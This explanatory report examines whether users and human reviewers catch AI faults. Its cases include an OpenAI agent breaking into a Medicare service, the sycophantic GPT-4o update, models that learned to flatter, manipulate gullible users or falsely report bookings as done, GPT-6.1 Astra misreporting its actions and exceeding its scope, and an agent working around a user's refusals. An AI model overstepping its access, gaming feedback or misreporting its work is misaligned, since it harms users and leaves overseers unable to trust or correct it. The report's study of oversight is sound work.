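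Finally, an agent can act where nobody is watching. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), after having trouble obtaining the figures, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved internal files that were not public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed any patient's records.

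This agent was not part of a released product. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". In IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, OpenAI describes the model as experimental and internal-only, not intended for public release and without the full safeguards of its public products. Because the agent had no users, the case isn't evidence that users fail to report unintended behaviour, but it does show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when only its developer and the website's owner could see it. A user who gave a released agent the same task and left it to work might see only the final figure, and would have no reason to object if it looked plausible.

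Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the service early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The team found it only because the company was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then took 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the service offline that evening, 88 days after the agent first got in.

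The agency had not noticed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had delayed the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it is better to notify people even with partial information.

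The email turned out to be incomplete. According to the email to Services Australia, OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the company's public statement at the end of September listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved.

If nobody witnesses an incident, someone can still find it later by searching the logs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI is now using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

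## Whether acting on user feedback brings a system closer to its intended behaviour

A developer who learns of a fault from users can correct it by hand, for instance by rewriting the system's instructions or restoring an earlier version, but someone has to decide what the complaints mean. The developer can also train the system on users' reactions, which treats every thumbs-up the same, whatever the reason for it. Training on ratings probably helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic after OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, and staff withdrew the update by hand after seeing how it behaved in use.

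### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the next year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several such changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding the signal seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

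Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

The checks before release gave mixed results. Offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts without real users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rulebook discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

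Two kinds of human feedback disagreed. Users far outnumbered the few experts, and their approval was measured in numbers, while the experts could only report an impression. But the experts knew the rules the system was meant to follow. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings, among other measures, to test whether users liked it. A model can do well on such a test because it has learned to earn thumbs-up, even if it hasn't become better.

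OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored its behaviour in use over the next two days. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

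OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals its staff watched that weekend, without saying how much it mattered. Users could approve of a model in a trial and help expose its faults a few days later because an A/B test measures averages, in which a small unhappy minority hardly shows. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a hundred of them had found the new behaviour disturbing, that would have been five million people, and a developer needs only a few clear complaints to start looking. Users can therefore help reveal a fault even when training on their feedback is a poor way to remove it.

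### How liking can outweigh candour

The effect of adding user ratings depends on how much weight they get relative to the other reward signals. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on his business plan, which is poor. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user liking. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on user liking. (All these scores are invented.) If user liking has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

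candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w > 0.3, which means user liking has more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight.

Below that point, the candid answer scores higher and training makes candour more likely, but above it the same ratings from the same users make flattery more likely. This may be how several harmless changes add up to a harmful one. Suppose user liking starts with 35% of the weight, and two separate changes each raise it by five percentage points. With either change alone, the weight is 40% and the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.66, so staff who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong. With both changes, the weight is 45% and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.665.

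OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the example, suppose OpenAI asks the user again a month later, when the plan has started to go wrong, and his liking for the flattering answer has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6. The flattering answer then needs more than 75% of the weight to win. Asking again later helps when people eventually find out that an answer was bad, but a user who never finds out is as satisfied after a month as he was on the first day.

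*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction from users, then using the prediction as a reward signal. The developer deliberately varied the weight given to this signal in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. A moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and an aggressive weight raised it by 28%. But with the aggressive weight, the model also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

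Saying goodbye likely earned Love reactions because of when users give feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from another team working on a live chat product, reports that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict ratings can therefore learn to score farewells highly even if they didn't cause the approval. The team also found that users often don't rate an early clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over asking what the user meant. Training on that signal would work against a developer who wants an agent to stop and ask when a task is unclear.

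*CharacterFlywheel* stopped training directly on predicted user reactions after an experiment failed. It now uses them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers, which limits how strongly training can optimise for them.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Researchers had found signs of this problem well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers then worked out which features predicted the preference. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6%, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

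In another experiment, they wrote corrections to 266 common misconceptions and compared them with persuasive answers that agreed with the user's mistake. The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned to score answers from a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

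Those raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but a ChatGPT user rating an answer may well hold them, and would then have more reason to enjoy being told he was right. User ratings are therefore probably more biased towards agreement than the ratings in this experiment.

Sharma and colleagues allowed that sycophancy may have causes other than human preferences. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before training against the preference model began, and that training increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was right. This evidence suggests that people reward flattery only in some cases, depending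 on factors including the subject and how open the user is to correction.

A bias that is small on average can still do serious harm if it is concentrated in a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes chatbots trained over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most approved of sound advice, but a gullible minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and it encouraged their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

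In an A/B test, such a chatbot would look like a slight improvement, because 98% of users would notice no difference and the other 2% would be happier. The experiment shows what training can do when even a few users reward harmful encouragement. It does not show how many real users would do so, because the researchers built that reaction into the simulation.

### Learning from what users write

Users who complain during a conversation often say what was wrong, so training on their messages should avoid some of the problems with ratings. Recent studies using real conversations have had mixed results.

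Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two large logs, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat records people using GPT models for daily tasks, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Conversations are therefore a far richer source of feedback than ratings, which few users give.

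Praise was rare, and in both logs the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than a random sample. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper ones. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its rules, and praised it to encourage it. Training on this praise would reward the model for breaking the developer's rules.

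Finding the feedback was hard too. Liu and colleagues had a language model label the same conversations. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61% really were, and it found only 36% of the feedback that people had found. Training on labels like these means training partly on messages that have nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

They then trained two models, Vicuna and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their simplest method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. On WildBench, a test of long and complex requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data. Mistral started from a much lower score and improved with the WildChat data, but hardly changed with the LMSYS data.

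A more careful method had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, use each complaint to rewrite the answer that had drawn it, and then trained the weaker model on the rewritten answers. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered random requests from the logs without seeing any feedback. With WildChat data, Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on the rewritten answers and 56.2 after training on the answers to random requests. On a set of shorter questions, the rewritten answers gave the higher score, 6.3 compared with 6.0. Most of the benefit thus came from imitating a better model, and using the complaints lowered performance on difficult requests.

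Liu and colleagues offer a possible reason. The requests in WildBench are clear and detailed, and training a model to guess what users left unsaid may teach it to follow clear instructions less closely. (AI judges did the scoring, and they may undervalue fixes that users prompted.)

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got more consistent results by using the next message to judge each word of the original answer. In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects that he said YES or NO only. The researchers show this objection to the same model and compute how likely it would have been, with the objection in view, to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for a word is

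ln [P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone)]

Suppose the model had a 50% chance of continuing after "YES", but a 5% chance given the user's objection. The signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the extra words less likely. The signal for "YES" is close to zero or positive, because the objection gives no reason to change it. Nobody has to label the message as praise or complaint, and a message on an unrelated subject produces almost no signal.

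They trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of dissatisfaction, correction or revision. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations drawn from WildChat at random. Its scores were:

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
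| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they shrink or disappear when the conversations are random. The other three models mostly improved too. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval without imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues' simplest method didn't use a stronger model either, but its results were less consistent. With the WildChat data, it raised Mistral's score on WildBench and lowered Vicuna's. The two studies used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from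 the method.

Training on user feedback could make a model more flattering or lead it away from the deploying organisation's policy, and none of the tests in the table measures either effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model towards whatever the user in the conversation wants. In a separate experiment with simulated users, the model quickly learned a user's preferred style, then quickly learned the opposite when the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges.

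That is useful for a user who likes short answers. But the algebra tutor's company allows only hints, and if enough students reply to a hint with "just give me the solution", the method may train the tutor to give solutions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users' messages may encourage a model to break its rules, and that their method doesn't separate harmless signals from hostile ones. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, but have not tested this.

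### When thanks do not mean success

People sometimes thank an assistant that has failed them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model trains every night on the attempts that seem to have pleased its users that day. He followed 127 runs, some for a simulated year, using models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone.

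Most runs took place in a simulated online shop. Each day the model tried to find and buy 30 products for a simulated customer, who reacted to each attempt. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score on a regular test, out of 100, rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there when the judge had access to the true outcome of every purchase. When the model judged its own work, the score rose at first and then fell.

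A third kind of judge was a separate small model that read only the customer's request and reaction. Kongsilp gave the customers realistic manners, so some gave up politely. One customer wanted loafers and left after the model bought nothing, writing "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this its top score, with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs with this judge, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its test scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

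Kongsilp then rebuilt the judge to check first whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and to ignore the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, the old judge had counted 15.8% of polite give-ups and complaints as successes, and the new one counted 1.0%. Four of the five runs with the new judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 for runs that learned from true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22.

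The later decline is puzzling, because at least 90% of what these four runs learned from had actually succeeded. But clear verdicts were rare, and the model had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the question open because some earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

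In a second simulation, an agent changed flight bookings and shop orders in a database that the customers could not see, so unlike the customers in the shop, they did not know what they had received. The judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, and their thanks were sincere, but the agent had failed at the task in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. One customer asked the agent to cancel all his flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task. After 30 days of training on such conversations, the larger model completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%.

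Some of that loss came from the nightly training itself. The same model also declined, to 13%, when it learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the runs that learned from true successes ended at 35% and those that learned from customers' thanks ended at 2%.

All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop himself. The company that owns the work also funded it. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, a habit simple enough for a single bad night to destroy. A large model that learns from millions of conversations would not collapse because of three polite customers. But the database problem does not depend on the model's size. If a customer doesn't know that a cancellation failed,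 nobody can learn of the failure from his thanks.

### What users are in a position to judge

The results make more sense given what each user could judge. The man who wanted only YES or NO had written the instruction himself and could see that the model had ignored it. The customer with the flights could not see what the agent had done. Someone who receives praise for a bad business plan knows how he feels about the answer but may not know whether it is true.

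Users are good judges of whether a system followed their instructions, but they often don't know the developer's rules or the deploying organisation's policy. Training on their feedback should therefore make a system better at doing what users ask, but can also make it worse at following rules that conflict with what they want.

Suppose an airline trains its customer service assistant on 100 conversations that customers approved of. In 80 of them the assistant handled the booking correctly, and in 20 it granted a refund that the airline's policy forbids. Training on all 100 reinforces both behaviours. Customer approval becomes much more useful if staff first check the conversations against the policy and remove the 20. They have to read only the conversations chosen for training. They can also remove conversations in which the assistant reported a cancellation that never happened, as long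 as they check the database as well as the conversation.

Using an AI judge to select training conversations is cheaper but less reliable. Williams and colleagues tried it with a booking assistant that had learned to tell users their booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This tactic also avoided admitting the error, and it was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

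A developer also needs to test the trained system with something other than the feedback used in training, and the test has to cover the situations where training may have gone wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their manipulative chatbots, and many scored no worse than before training. When only 2% of users had been gullible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. For OpenAI in April 2025, the experts who thought something felt off were the people best placed to run a different kind of test.

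### Letting behaviour problems block a release

After the rollback, OpenAI decided to give such doubts more weight. Until then, it had used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not by itself stop a release. OpenAI now promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would do so even if the only evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional phase in which users could comment before a launch.

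Under this rule, a few experts could have stopped the April update even though users approved of it. But someone still has to decide how strong an impression must be to delay a product that users like, because the promise sets no threshold.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

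According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Users might well have rated such an agent highly, since it finished more of their tasks. But if it misreported what it had done, they would have based their ratings on a false account, like the customer who gave thanks for cancelled flights.

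It is not publicly known what part human testers played in OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model was not honest with testers about its actions. Those testers may have been experts who noticed the false accounts while working with the model, or staff running automated tests that compared its accounts with a log of its actions.

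The difference matters for judging whether OpenAI has kept its promise. In April 2025 the measurements were good and only the experts' impressions were bad. The case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was much easier to make, because its measurements were bad and OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems the summer before. None of these accounts mentions an A/B test or says whether any users outside OpenAI had tried the model and liked it. The decision shows that OpenAI will now hold back a model over its behaviour, but not that it would do so because a few experts were uneasy when test scores were good and users were satisfied.

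## Whether human reviewers catch wrong outputs and actions

The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update could judge the whole model over many conversations, but most people who check a deployed AI system judge one output or action at a time, often within seconds. How much protection they provide depends on what share of the wrong outputs and actions they catch. Researchers have studied this for doctors who see an AI system's advice before they decide, and more recently for people who approve an agent's actions.

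### Why people go along with wrong advice

Automation bias, or trusting an automated system too readily, first drew researchers' attention in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes a wrong dose because the software suggested it. She makes an error of omission if she misses a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning.

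In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises them as arguing that people rely on automation and adopt its advice unchecked because of how they allocate their attention. Suppose an AI system gets one answer in a hundred wrong, and each answer takes two minutes to check. A reviewer who checks them all spends more than three hours for every error she finds. Leaving answers unchecked to do her other work is sensible most of the time, but she can't know in advance which answer is wrong.

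Language models may strengthen the bias, because they explain their advice fluently and people find fluent explanations credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Two experiments with doctors

The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

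The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the very experienced, 82.3% and 45.5%. So even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The fall seems larger than the harm from bad advice alone, because the higher figures include any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. But bad advice still seems worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

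*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent experiment, found a much lower figure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI system's estimate in front of them. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched their answer to match the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

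The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI could not have misled the expert because it was right or already agreed with them. The share of wrong suggestions that misled an expert must therefore be higher. The experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first makes people less likely to over-rely on AI.

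Time pressure did not make the pathology experts give in more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. This finding is tentative because the researchers had only enough usable data for descriptive statistics.

### What makes reviewers better or worse

The size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts.

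Tasks differ mainly in how hard it is to verify the AI's output independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the system more as verification gets harder. This is part of the reason explanations from the AI have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A lawyer can quickly check an answer that points to a particular clause of a contract. But checking an AI's explanation of why a shadow on a scan is harmless may take as much skill as reading the scan, and the explanation may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

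Small differences in the interface can also affect how many errors reviewers correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. An organisation that lets reviewers accept an output with one click, but requires them to fill in five fields to correct it, is therefore likely to catch fewer errors.

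There is less evidence on the effect of making reviewers answer for the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners who use AI agents, 30.8% said they handle permission requests more carefully at work than on personal projects. They may be more careful because they answer to an employer, or just because more is at stake.

Expertise helps, but it is unclear how much. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised experiment in which 20 radiologists in training assessed written cases of possible breast cancer. Those with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If a junior trainee had an even chance of accepting a wrong estimate, a senior trainee's chance would be about 8%. With so few participants, the true effect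 could be much smaller. Experience protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment far less.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

A person who approves an agent's actions faces a similar task but may have to judge hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

An Anthropic study published in August 2026 measured how well human reviewers catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

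Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the later figure may partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier in auto mode, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

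| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that refused any command the tester or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the tester would have gained only 0.6 percentage points.

That gain would have been larger if the testers and the classifier had missed commands for unrelated reasons. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. They refused 6 of the 116 that it allowed, compared with the 17 they would have refused at the same rate. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

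### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. It had an interest in finding that people are poor at judging which commands to approve and that its classifier is better.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, and would recognise the name of an important folder. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a programmer rushing to finish something. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look like a natural next step. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

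Anthropic supplemented the study with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

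This comparison is much weaker than the controlled study. Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other at random, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has ten sessions with serious harm, and the system flags all ten. If it flags 159 manually approved sessions in total and 417 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes did equal harm. (These counts are invented.)

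### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence because most commands are safe. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses 30 in a thousand could be catching every dangerous command or none of them. The planted commands are far better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer to each.

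Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse single actions. A likely reason is that a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user is the best judge of whether he wants that. To judge a command, he first has to work out what it would do. A plan also comes before the work starts, which is a natural time to decide, while a prompt to approve a single action interrupts him in the middle of something else.

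A user may reject a plan because he has thought of a better idea, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to ask for a change, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either. Reviewing plans is a good way to find out that an agent has misunderstood the task, but something else has to catch mistakes in carrying out a good plan. For example, an agent might propose to remove old backups and then delete the current ones.

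In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest that people should review the effects of commands instead. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows which files each command changed or deleted. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using this system noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so they stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject.

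On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99% of the time) with fewer interruptions for the user. People would still have to notice the wrong changes in the final list, but a list of deleted files is easier to understand than a command that might delete them. But holding back changes can't undo a password leak, so the file system prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

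### What happens outside the laboratory

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let this happen. They judged that failures of user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent asked for approval but the prompt didn't show what the command would do (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

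Public reports can't show how often reviewers catch bad actions, because people write about the files they lost and seldom about the commands they refused. The reports do show that bad actions often go ahead because nobody reviewed them. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of the harm could not be fully undone.

Many users let an agent act without asking. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all these sessions, and users caught 13.6% of those they saw, users would stop only about 10% of them overall.

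Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver some code, said he would not read anything and would test it afterwards.

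These are self-reports, which probably overstate how carefully people read. Even so, nearly half said they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The two groups may simply differ, or careful reading may often not be enough because prompts can be uninformative, like those in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

Of the practitioners, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous, but a harmful request that is expected would get the least scrutiny.

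Even when a reviewer correctly refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to do the task. One practitioner refused several requests from an agent while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. The new approach might have been acceptable, but he couldn't tell whether it was. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

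### Letting users write the rules in advance

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. One apparent solution is for users to set rules once, so that the agent asks only about cases the rules don't settle.

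Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

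Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. Others saw only the actions a model referred to them. The rest first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, and chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

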